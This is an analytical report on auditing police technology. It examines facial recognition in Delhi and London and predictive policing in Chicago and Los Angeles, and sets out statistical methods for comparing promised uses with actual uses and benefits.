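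The figures may measure different things. The software proposes that two photos show the same child, and somebody still has to confirm the match and trace the family. If 2% was the share of proposed matches that proved correct, 3,000 matches would have meant about 60 children. If 2% was the share of all missing children whom the software could match, the first claim might still hold. An auditor would need to know how many children had gone home, and how many of them the police would have traced without the software.

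The police were soon using the software for other purposes. Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify ‘habitual protesters’*, citing The Indian Express, reports that they had used it at three Independence Day and Republic Day events before December 2019. That month, during protests against a new citizenship law, they used it to screen the crowd at a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They had filmed earlier protests and now ran the footage through the software to look for "law and order suspects". Marda (2020), citing newspaper reports, adds that they used it to keep out "miscreants who could raise slogans".

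The citizenship protests had turned deadly, and Indian authorities argued that a country with too few police needed the technology. A critic quoted by Dawn objected that its use had "strayed from finding missing children" to peaceful gatherings. Both can be right, because a tool can be useful at a rally even if nobody openly decided to use it there. But shouting a slogan is not a crime, and keeping hecklers away from a politician is very different from finding children or preventing violence.

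Later uses were closer to ordinary detective work. The police searched for suspects in the 2020 riots, the clashes at Delhi's Red Fort during the 2021 farmers' protest, and the 2022 Jahangirpuri riots, according to a news report that Mahiti Adhikar (2022) reposted. They treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match and investigated further before taking legal action.

In 2022 the police also described the system's limits in reply to a freedom of information request. They said they generally restricted it to missing persons, "heinous cases" and the identification of dead bodies. The reply appears in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), a challenge that A. A. Rahim, a member of India's upper house, brought before the Supreme Court. The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026) summarises the police position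 as missing and dead people only, which omits heinous cases. That category and the word "generally" gave the police room to search for people accused of murder, but not obviously for everyone with a police record.

### The student protests of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over leaked papers from NEET, a national entrance examination. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a political group, led the protest with student organisations. According to Rahim's petition, the crowd peaked at more than 10,000. After clashes with protesters in July, the police installed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. The petition also alleges that the police used a camera vehicle, smart glasses that recognise faces and an app for checking fingerprints.

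According to a police source in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026), the units were meant to stop people with criminal records from using the gathering to cause trouble. Police used the cameras to look for wanted people and absconders, but also for "history-sheeters" and "bad characters", Indian police terms for people whom officers monitor because of their records. Officials said they had used similar units at earlier gatherings.

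In August the police defended the deployment in an affidavit to the Supreme Court. They said that between 20 and 26 July the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests only to find those with criminal record* reports that they denied building profiles of everyone present or collecting personal information about peaceful protesters without a record. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, told the court that "Facial recognition only captures hardened criminals," according to LiveLaw's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026).

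Mehta's statement can't be literally true, because the cameras scanned the faces of passers-by to compare them with police records, as police sources had told Mehrotra. The affidavit's narrower claim, that the system keeps no profile of people who don't match, could be true, but an outsider would need access to the system to check it.

The police figures also fit badly with the description "hardened criminals". NDTV's *Face Scan Done, Cops Now Zero In On Delhi Protesters* reports that 989 of the 2,873 people had serious records, for offences such as murder, rape, kidnapping and robbery. The affidavit puts the other 1,884, almost two-thirds, in a catch-all category of other offences, according to Civilsdaily's civil service exam-preparation article *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*. Some of those offences may be serious, but the affidavit doesn't specify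 whether the people had been convicted, were awaiting trial or had merely been named in a case. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that the police did tell the court their investigators would examine only those with records of serious offences.

### Twenty-five people who were in jail

According to Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw*, Indian Express reporters then compared the names of 205 of the flagged people with police, jail and court records. Of these, 101 were accused of murder, 61 of rape, six of sexual offences against children and 37 of attempted murder. At least 25 of the 205 were in a Delhi prison on the day the system placed them at the protest. The system flagged 21 of those 25 on 25 July.

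Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) describes these false matches as at least 25 of the 2,873 people flagged. The reporters checked only 205 names, so the known errors are about 12% of the names checked, though less than 1% of everyone flagged. The true error rate among those 205 could be higher, because a jail record can reveal a false match only if the person was in jail that day. The check would have missed a case where the software confused a student with someone who was at home across the city.

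The 12% can't simply be applied to the rest of the list either. People accused of murder are more likely to be in custody than people accused of minor offences, so the same check would probably find fewer impossible matches among the remaining names, even if the software had made mistakes about them just as often. The concentration on 25 July may also point to a fault that day, perhaps in the database, rather than a steady rate of error.

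The police say they take no action on a match alone, because officers must first verify in the field that the person was there. This is a reasonable safeguard, and it ought to catch errors like these 25. But the police gave the Supreme Court the figure of 2,873 while verification was still pending, and the court relied on the list before the newspaper published its findings.

### The Supreme Court case

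On 18 August 2026 the Supreme Court set up a five-member committee under retired judge R. Subhash Reddy to investigate violence by police and protesters. Its remit includes the surveillance of protesters and whether this respected their rights to privacy and free assembly. The court kept the broader constitutional questions for itself, according to TaxGuru's *SC Constitutes Five Member High Power Enquiry Committee Headed By Former Judge*. The court set 10 September as the next date for the newer petitions.

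On 1 September the court ended the criminal cases arising from the protests of 20 to 25 July across India, after the government agreed not to pursue them. Sabrang India's *NEET Protests* explains that, as an exception, the police may open a new case concerning the 2,873 people on the list, but only for bodily harm or the destruction of public property, and those affected can still challenge it. Chief Justice Surya Kant stressed that the court was not calling the 2,873 offenders. Vrinda Grover, a lawyer, pointed out that the police had claimed only that they were present, not that they had taken part in an offence. Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India* reports both remarks.

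Mehta told the court that the exception would cover only people with records of "grave and heinous" offences, according to LiveLaw's *Student Protests Live Updates From Supreme Court Hearing* (2026). Yet he asked for permission to proceed against all 2,873 people on the list, including the 1,884 in the residual category. Students who marched but have no police record no longer face a case over the protests, while someone whom the software wrongly matched with an old record may have to prove that they weren't there.

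The order of 1 September did not decide whether the police may scan a protest at all. Rahim had asked the court to stop them until Parliament passes a law authorising and regulating the practice. The petition also cites a police reply confirming that nobody had carried out a privacy impact assessment. In a parallel case, the Delhi High Court asked whether any standard procedure governs policing at protest sites, according to The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny*. A lawyer opposing the petition in that case called it "luxury litigation", arguing that protests at Jantar Mantar are routinely recorded and that protesters film each other anyway.

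### London's arrests

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes far more about its live facial recognition than the police in New Orleans or Delhi. The Met announced in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that its deployments had led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter of those arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Since the Met began using the technology, it had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned.

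The force has good individual cases to support these figures. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* describes two from south London, where the force has tested fixed cameras instead of van-mounted ones. In October 2025 the cameras picked out a man who had broken the conditions of his electronic tag in a case of strangulation and assaults on an emergency worker, and a court later sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In November they found a registered sex offender wanted on suspicion of breaching his conditions.

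The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) used the same annual report to argue that most of the people flagged by the cameras were not serious wanted criminals, and that scanning more than three million faces a year to find the rest was disproportionate. This contradicts the Met's statement less directly than it seems to, because the Met was describing only the people it had arrested, while the campaigners were describing everyone the cameras had flagged. Fewer than half of the year's 2,077 alerts led to an arrest.

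An alert can be useful without leading to an arrest. A watchlist can include people under court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders, and officers may stop one of them, find that he is complying and let him go. The Met could reasonably count that as useful supervision, but not as the capture of a wanted criminal. Finding a missing child would not add to the 962 arrests either, so that figure does not measure one of the most sympathetic uses of live cameras.

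Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the Met wanted 347. A third category contains another 85, probably people who had broken court-imposed conditions. These add up to 981, which is 19 more than the 962 arrests, most likely because the categories overlap. For example, the Met might want a man for a new assault when the courts already want him for missing a hearing about an old one. If so, an auditor can't treat the categories as separate parts of the total. Dividing each by 962 would give shares totalling about 102%.

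The categories also show who wanted a person, but not for what offence. Someone wanted by the courts may have missed a hearing for shoplifting or for rape, and the Metropolitan Police used the phrase "from shoplifting to rape" to describe the 540 people it caught with the technology in 2024. The three totals therefore can't show whether the cameras mostly catch thieves, as critics complain. The figure for violence against women and girls can't show this either, because up to three-quarters of the arrests were for other offences, which could include both thefts and murders. To decide between the Met's account and its critics', an auditor would need the offence behind each arrest, with each person counted once, under their most serious offence.

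### Ten false alerts

The Met reported ten false alerts in the year, none of which led to an arrest. Government Technology's *LFR leading to arrests in London* gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is ten divided by more than three million faces. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different risks. A commuter who isn't on the watchlist has about a one in 300,000 chance of being wrongly flagged as she walks past the cameras. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which is about one in 200. If the cameras scanned 300,000 faces on a street where no wanted people ever went and produced a single alert, the rate of false alerts per face scanned would still be 0.0003%, but 100% of alerts would be false.

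Even the higher rate is low, and the consequences were mild. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups with any precision, but a share that high is a reason to look for one. A proper test would compare that share with the share of black people among the faces scanned, which may be quite different from their share of London's population if the vans go to particular areas.

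London's 0.5% and Delhi's 12% cannot be fairly compared. Officers in London stand near the cameras and can question a person within moments, so they discover many mistakes on the spot. A newspaper found the 25 errors in Delhi by searching jail records several weeks after the protest. The Delhi figure also covers only a selected group of people accused of serious crimes, not all alerts.

### What each case teaches an auditor

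New Orleans shows why an auditor should start from arrests as well as the use log. The consultant started from requests officers had filed, so could not have found alerts sent to officers' phones. Checking arrests against the log might have exposed Project NOLA two years earlier. For the same reason, an ordinance should define a "use" to include any request to an outside body and any alert from one.

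Outsiders could check Delhi's list because it contained names and dates. If the police had published only the total of 2,873, the reporters could not have discovered that some of those people were in prison. The disclosure was awkward for the police, but it gave the court and the people on the list a way to challenge the matches. An auditor can do the same checks confidentially, which would be better for people whose names should never have been on the list.

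London's Metropolitan Police already holds most of the data an auditor would need. A single table could show why the person behind each alert was on the watchlist, the offence, the stop and the outcome in court, with missing people counted separately. Readers could then see how often the cameras find violent offenders compared with people who missed a court hearing over a minor theft.

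## Did predictive policing deliver the benefit it promised?

A police force can count the people it finds with facial recognition, but crime-prediction software is meant to prevent shootings and burglaries, and police can't count crimes that didn't happen. Researchers and inspectors general tried to establish whether such programmes had prevented any crime in Chicago and Los Angeles, but neither city had introduced its programme in a way that made the question easy to answer.

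### Chicago's list

Chicago's police presented the Strategic Subject List as a way to help people. According to *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* (Morris, 2016), the original premise was that social workers would reach people at risk before they became caught up in violence. The pilot began in March 2013 and aimed to reduce gun violence. Federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the list and its successor.

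Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the first version using only arrest and homicide records. Suppose police arrested Andre with Ben, and on another day arrested Ben with Carl, who was later killed. Ben would have a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and Andre a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and converted the total into a risk of being killed relative to the general public. The estimated risk rose faster and faster as links accumulated, so the researchers capped it at "500+". The model used no information about whether the person had ever hurt anyone.

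The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then changed the selection based on their own intelligence, and the final list had 426 people.

District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. For *Predictions put into practice* (2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Officers mostly just contacted people on the list, by visiting their homes or approaching them if they happened to see them. Only one district formally offered help. Its commander and someone from a non-profit visited people to warn them of the danger they were in, but RAND couldn't find out whether anyone later received a service. The researchers also attended 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for crime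 in their areas, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of those presentations.

RAND first looked for a citywide effect and concluded that the list had not caused the decline in homicides, which were already falling. The analysis found a drop of about 3.9 homicides a month when the list was introduced. The researchers then reran it with false starting dates, and using February 2013, before the list existed, produced a larger drop of 6.3.

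To measure the effect on individuals, RAND needed people who resembled those on the list but weren't on it. The police had refused to choose by lottery, but headquarters had left off some people with high scores, which made a comparison possible. RAND started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave the most weight to those whose ages, arrests, police contacts and risk scores best matched those of people on the list. This produced the equivalent of 273 comparable people. Their average risk score was still lower (209 against 269), so the researchers adjusted for the remaining difference.

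RAND found no significant difference between people on the list and the matched group in their risk of being the victim of a murder or shooting over the following year. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group.

The finding on murder is imprecise because only three of the 426 people on the list died by homicide that year. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 70% in the risk of murder to almost a fourfold increase. RAND's figures also show that the pilot could have done little to reduce homicides across the city. Chicago had 405 in that period, so if the police had saved all three victims on the list, there would still have been 402.

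Chicago police told the researchers that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, which explains the extra arrests. RAND also considered whether police attention had provoked more shootings and thought it unlikely, although the records lacked a shooting date for four of the nine people. Catching people who shoot others is a benefit, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, but not the one social workers were meant to bring. The police got it by searching a list of likely victims for suspects.

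According to Morris, the police replied that RAND had studied an early version of the programme, which had since "evolved greatly". They were already using version 5. By then, the Illinois researchers had reported much better forecasts, with 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure measures only how accurate the forecasts were. If officers had those names at the time, each correct forecast was also violence they had failed to prevent.

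Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By July 2018, the list had grown to 399,412 people, because the police now scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year period, even for a non-violent misdemeanour. The later versions counted factors such as previous gunshot injuries, age at last arrest and weapons arrests. Yet someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, although the programme was supposed to protect likely victims. The police explained that victims, unlike arrestees, had no identification number in their system.

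By this stage, one programme officially used the scores to help decide whom to connect with social services, and another, which sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, allowed commanders to consider them. An offer of services could also expose people to harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department did not monitor how officers used the scores, so no one can tell from its records what share of that use was for help. It also failed to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Chicago closed the scoring programme in November 2019.

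### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

Operation LASER began in 2011 in Newton, one of the Los Angeles Police Department's 21 areas, and later spread to 16 of them. It aimed to reduce gun and gang crime by removing repeat offenders from a neighbourhood. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any previous arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each relevant police contact in the past two years. From 2017, each recent violent arrest and each recent gun incident earned five points. The 12 people with the most points became the area's "chronic offenders". Each area was expected to fill all 12 places, even if few violent people lived there.

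Many areas departed from this system. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes visits to eight areas. Five chose people on officers' informal recommendations, two didn't use points at all, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

Of the 637 people in the database, 112 (18%) had zero points. They are the clearest cases of people listed without the required basis, although some may have had a qualifying record that nobody had added up. A breakdown of points existed for only 255 people. Of those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no such arrest involving a gun. Listing them didn't necessarily break the rules, because they could still qualify through gang membership or parole, but it is hard to call someone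 with one arrest for a violent crime a violent repeat offender.

Being on the list seems to have changed little for many of these people. Almost 30% had no activity recorded under their names. When officers went looking for someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The database recorded arrests, but the inspector general usually couldn't tell whether LASER had led to them or an analyst had just noted them afterwards.

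LASER also marked out zones for extra patrols. The research firm that helped to design the programme credited it with a 56% fall in Newton's homicides, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the inspector general found that violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4% in the rest of the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas, and the same or worse in six.

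It wasn't even clear how much patrolling the zones had received. The official total for 2018 was 138,498 hours, but unoccupied police cars accounted for 51% of it. The department argued that an empty police car still deters crime. That is plausible on a shopping street, but three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of all the hours.

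The records for PredPol were no better. Los Angeles used this commercial software, which was based on earthquake research and marked small boxes on a map, against car theft and theft from cars. Two systems logged the time that officers spent in the boxes. For the Devonshire area, one showed 3,877 hours and the other 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. About 74% of visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably just driving past.

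One of those systems recorded a 41% rise in patrol time in the boxes between 2017 and 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures because the logs conflicted and other factors could have affected crime. Los Angeles shut LASER down in 2019 (Thomas, 2024, *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*).

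### The founders' trial and The Markup's test

PredPol's supporters could cite a field experiment. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions over a total of 510 days. Each day, a police analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes to patrol, 20 for each of two shifts in two of the divisions and 20 for the whole day in the third. A random draw decided whose boxes the officers would get, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. On the algorithm's days, 4.2% of burglaries and vehicle crimes fell inside its boxes, compared with 2.2% for the analysts. The paper also reports that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%.

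That 7.4% comes from the algorithm's days alone, not from a comparison with the analysts' days. The researchers looked at whether crime was lower when officers spent longer in the boxes, and estimated about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. They extended this trend back to zero minutes and estimated that an average division would have had 58.17 crimes a week without such patrols. At the usual amount of patrol, the estimate is 4.3 crimes lower.

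The trial included no planned days without patrols, and patrol minutes weren't set at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls. They would have had less time on days with many burglaries, so crime could look lower on days of heavy patrol even if the patrols did nothing. The same distortion should have affected the analysts' days, but the link between patrol and crime was only half as strong on those days, which is some evidence in favour of the algorithm. However, the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

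By the paper's totals, the Foothill division had 346 crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the algorithm's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. Comparing the randomly assigned days therefore doesn't show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. It may have, because a trial of this size could easily have missed a difference of a few per cent.

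Two of the paper's seven authors founded PredPol and three sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for police forces that took part. These ties make independent trials more valuable, though they don't show that the result is wrong. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a RAND study of a separate programme in Louisiana, found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. However, the trial may have been too small to detect one, and some districts may not have followed the programme closely.

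The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, tested PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018 with the crimes reported to police. A forecast counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type took place in the predicted location during the predicted patrol shift. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, or under 0.5%, were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

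Plainfield suited this test because its police had hardly used the software. A patrol can scare a thief away and make a correct prediction look wrong, so The Markup left out the 129 boxes that officers had visited. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) quotes Captain David Guarino as saying, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." But it also reports that the company's website carried a testimonial from a former Plainfield sergeant, who wrote that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

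The company, by then called Geolitica and about to close, did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

The success rate of under half a percent was low partly because PredPol issued far more forecasts than there were reported crimes to predict. It issued 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, where people reported only about one crime a day of the predicted types. If the software had predicted every one, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been correct, or slightly more where boxes overlapped.

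The Markup also calculated that the forecasts had matched 34 of the 336 relevant crimes, or 10%. This measure is much closer to the one Mohler and colleagues used, and the result is higher than their 4.2%. But that doesn't prove PredPol worked better in Plainfield, because a force that marks more of its territory will match more crimes by chance. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers didn't have the map being tested, 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes and 2.1% in the analyst's, while about 1% would have fallen in random boxes. The Markup gives no analyst or random baseline for Plainfield.

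The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. PredPol may well have chosen better boxes than a busy analyst, even if the predicted crime did not occur there more than 99% of the time. Whether that matters depends on what officers do in those boxes. They have to patrol somewhere, but the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that police attention can also do harm: "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

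Supporters had also promised fairer policing, and the evidence for that is similarly divided. In 2021 The Markup found that PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions disproportionately sent officers to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A second paper on the Los Angeles trial, which the inspector general summarises, found no significant change in the proportion of arrestees who were from minorities. But the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have been sending officers to similar neighbourhoods.

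### Why benefit is harder to audit than use

Suppose the software predicts car theft at a car park tonight, an officer spends an hour there, and nobody steals a car. An auditor can confirm from the log that the officer used the forecast. To conclude that the software prevented a theft, the auditor also needs to know whether a thief would have come if the officer had not been there, and whether the officer would have gone there without the forecast.

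An auditor can't judge whether predictive policing delivered its promised benefit from one evening, and has to compare many. Comparing them with evenings before police used the software can mislead, because crime also rises and falls for other reasons, as it did in Chicago. LASER's zones are also hard to judge this way because police chose them for their high gun crime, and a place picked after an unusually bad year will often improve the next year, whatever the police do.

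Comparison areas help separate a programme's effect from a citywide trend, because the trend affects them too. But the city has to leave those areas out of the programme, and Chicago introduced its list everywhere at once. Los Angeles expanded LASER in stages, but in 2015 it gave priority to areas with high violent crime, so the areas still waiting were not a fair comparison.

Even if the auditor finds a good match, the programme must still be the main difference between the two places. In Newton and three other areas of Los Angeles, a special operations centre combined LASER with several other strategies against violent crime. If crime fell there, any of them could have been responsible.

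Forecasts also change where police look, which changes the data an auditor would use to check them. A good forecast can look wrong because the patrol it prompted deterred a burglary. Patrols also come across crimes nobody would have reported, such as drug deals, and these make the forecast look right. If the software learns from those records, it may send officers back to the same corner. Lists of people have the same weakness. Detectives who search a list for suspects will probably arrest more people from it, which will make the list seem to have predicted who would commit shootings.

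A police force can avoid much of this if it plans the audit before it switches the software on. It can decide by lottery where and when officers see the forecasts, and record patrols automatically. It can also produce forecasts and withhold them from officers, as police in Kent, England, did for 58 days in the PredPol trial. That tests the forecasts' accuracy without patrols based on them affecting the result. Testing whether the forecasts help prevent crime takes much longer, particularly for murder, because there are so few cases.

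### New promises in Europe

According to Thomas, the EU's AI Act bans some systems that make predictions about individuals from their characteristics or personality traits, but not systems that forecast where crime will happen. Software like PredPol could therefore remain legal in the EU, while a list like Chicago's would be closer to what the Act bans. The Act also exempts national security. It treats the two kinds of system differently even though the evidence of benefit is thin for both.

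British police are still promising that technology will prevent crime. *Fighting crime with code* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bedfordshire's force is using AI, virtual reality and facial recognition to "stop crime before it happens", and gives domestic abuse and child exploitation as the leading examples. Few people would oppose preventing either. *Policing and AI*, a page from the research network SPRITE+, lists forecasts of crime hotspots among the uses of AI that British forces are already trying out or running. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for independent tests before any such system goes into use, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

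The promise made for PoliceAI, a national hub, is easier to check. The hub could free up 3,000 officers for front-line work by automating administration, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026). An auditor could test this in a few years if forces record now how many hours their officers spend on paperwork.

In November 2026 a committee of MPs began to examine whether new police technologies are delivering their intended benefits. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) notes that the government is unhappy with patchy adoption across forces and wants to buy technology nationally and deploy it faster. But patchy adoption lets auditors compare forces that have a tool with forces that don't. If every force gets the same software in the same month, auditors lose that comparison, as happened in Chicago. The government could preserve it by introducing the software to a few forces at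 a time, in random order.

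## How can promised and actual uses be compared in numbers?

Police and their critics can get very different percentages from the same use log if they disagree about what counts as a promise or as one use. An auditor should therefore settle both definitions before opening the log. The auditor lists every promise, turns each into a category, obtains the log and sorts its entries into those categories without knowing how each use turned out. The auditor calculates each category's share of uses only after these steps, and states what the log can't show.

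### From promises to categories

Grant applications, council minutes and sales material can all contain promises. The auditor needs the source and date of each one, because a statement made after a tool was approved can't have influenced the approval. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, police use licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that record passing cars in a database officers can search. The digital-rights group EFF reports that after the city installed the cameras, the police chief told the press they helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". An auditor can still compare the cameras' actual use with that description, but can't assume the city had it in mind when it approved them.

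Political scientists face the same problem with election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed et al., 2016) compared pledges with results in 12 countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if researchers could gather evidence on whether the promised action or outcome had happened, which excluded lines such as "we support fair treatment for all". By that standard, the Michigan police's claim that their phone trackers were "vital to the war on terrorism" is too vague to test. Tracking "a suspected terrorist" is specific enough, but the auditor still has to write a rule for which entries count. For example, an entry might count if the case file names a terrorism offence or a counterterrorism unit asked for the search.

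Two readers applying the rule separately should get the same answer. Nine researchers tried this with part of a Canadian party's manifesto. Between them they marked 99 statements as pledges, and on average any two researchers had both marked 74% of them. Agreement was higher on whether pledges had been kept. Seven researchers judged 40 pledges using evidence gathered by a colleague, without knowing that colleague's verdict, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. Because they all used the same evidence, the test didn't cover disagreements about where to look. Still, auditors may well find it harder to agree on what the police promised than on whether they did it.

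The 74% figure leaves out statements that nobody marked, and an auditor should do the same when a category is rare. Suppose two readers sort 100 log entries. One marks entries 3 and 8 as terrorism, and the other marks entries 15 and 40. They agree on 96 of the 100 entries but on none of those marked as terrorism.

### Sorting the log without knowing the results

The readers shouldn't know the result of a use when they classify it. Otherwise they may file a search under "missing child" because it found one, and file a similar search under "drugs" because it ended in a drug arrest. The promised use would then look more successful than it was.

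Hiding the results is harder than covering a column. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) lists why some reviews couldn't go ahead in a similar exercise in California, where prosecutors review case files with signs of race removed. In Monterey County, reviewers already knew the case or saw identifying information 637 times, and the narrative was incomplete or missing 563 times. The redaction left in information related to race 297 times and made the text hard to read 418 times, so stricter redaction would probably have reduced the first problem but worsened the second. In an audit, readers from outside the force would at least be less likely to remember the case. Entries that nobody can read blind should be counted separately.

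Police logs are also messy. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 incident logs from a British force for signs that someone was vulnerable. Officers had typed the entries under pressure and in their own shorthand, and several people had often added overlapping updates on the same incident. A language model may be the only practical way to sort millions of such entries, but the auditor would need to compare a random sample of its answers with those of human readers.

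### What does a zero show?

None of the 128 investigations from 2014 in the Michigan log concerned terrorism. Terrorism's share of that year's recorded investigations is therefore exactly zero, with no sampling error.

The police might reply that 2014 was an unusual year. To test this, the auditor can treat the 128 investigations as a sample and ask how high the underlying rate could be. If each investigation has a probability *p* of concerning terrorism, the chance that none of the 128 does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 128 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives

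*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023.

The underlying rate is therefore below about 2.3% at 95% confidence. If it were higher, the chance of a year without a terrorism case would be less than 5%.

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases, which here also gives 2.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who may wrongly conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a complication. The upper limit is higher when a log has fewer cases. The 13 official facial recognition searches in New Orleans led to no arrests of people the software had matched, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 21% for the underlying arrest rate.

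The calculation assumes that cases are independent and that the probability stays constant, as O’Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. Terrorism investigations probably break both assumptions, since one plot could lead police to use a tracker ten times in a week and then not again for years. The 2.3% is a rough guide, and also depends on the police labelling their cases correctly.

It is also an upper bound, and using it as an estimate would imply that the Michigan trackers were used in about three terrorism investigations a year when the log contains none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend starting from whatever else is known, which in Michigan might be the number of terrorism investigations the state police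 opened in other years, with or without a tracker.

### How complete is the log?

A use share covers only recorded uses. To estimate how many uses went unrecorded, an auditor can compare the log with a separately compiled list, such as uses mentioned in court files.

Suppose the log contains 200 uses, the court files reveal 150, and 60 appear in both. The log therefore caught 60 of the 150 uses in the court files, or 40%. If it caught the same proportion of all uses, then 200 is 40% of the total:

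200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

The two lists together contain 290 different uses, so about 210 appear in neither.

Unlogged uses can change the use share a lot. If 20 of the 200 logged uses were searches for missing people, those searches make up 10% of the log. With an estimated 300 unlogged uses, the true share could be anywhere from 4%, if none of them was such a search, to 64%, if all of them were. The auditor can narrow that range by reading the court files on the 90 uses that appear only there.

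The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that a use in the court files is no more or less likely to be in the log than any other use. This assumption often fails. Careful officers may both fill in the log and mention the tracker in court, while careless ones do neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low. The estimate can instead be too high if one unit keeps a log and a different unit tells the courts.

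Secrecy like Baltimore's doesn't necessarily distort the estimate. If a force hid a random half of its uses from the court files, those files would contain 75 uses in the example, 30 of them also in the log, and the estimate would still be 500. But if officers mostly hid the uses they had also left out of the log, the estimate would be too low.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how much dependence between lists can change an estimate. A US government report had used two lists to count killings by police over eight years. There were 1,681 deaths on both lists, 1,939 on only the first and 1,704 on only the second. The report assumed the lists were independent and estimated a total of 7,427. Lum and Ball thought that deaths that attracted attention were more likely to be on both lists. They measured how strongly such lists overlapped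 in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, using at least three lists for each country, and applied similar overlaps to the American data. The estimate rose to about 10,000. This correction assumes that American records overlap in much the same way as records of those conflicts, which is uncertain, but it is plausible that the original estimate was too low.

A worse problem arises when one list is used to compile the other. According to Sophos News (2015), the *USA Today* reporters who traced Baltimore's uses to court cases started from vague notes in the police log, such as "directional finding equipment". Their matches therefore can't show how complete the log was. To measure that, someone would have to search the court files without using the log.

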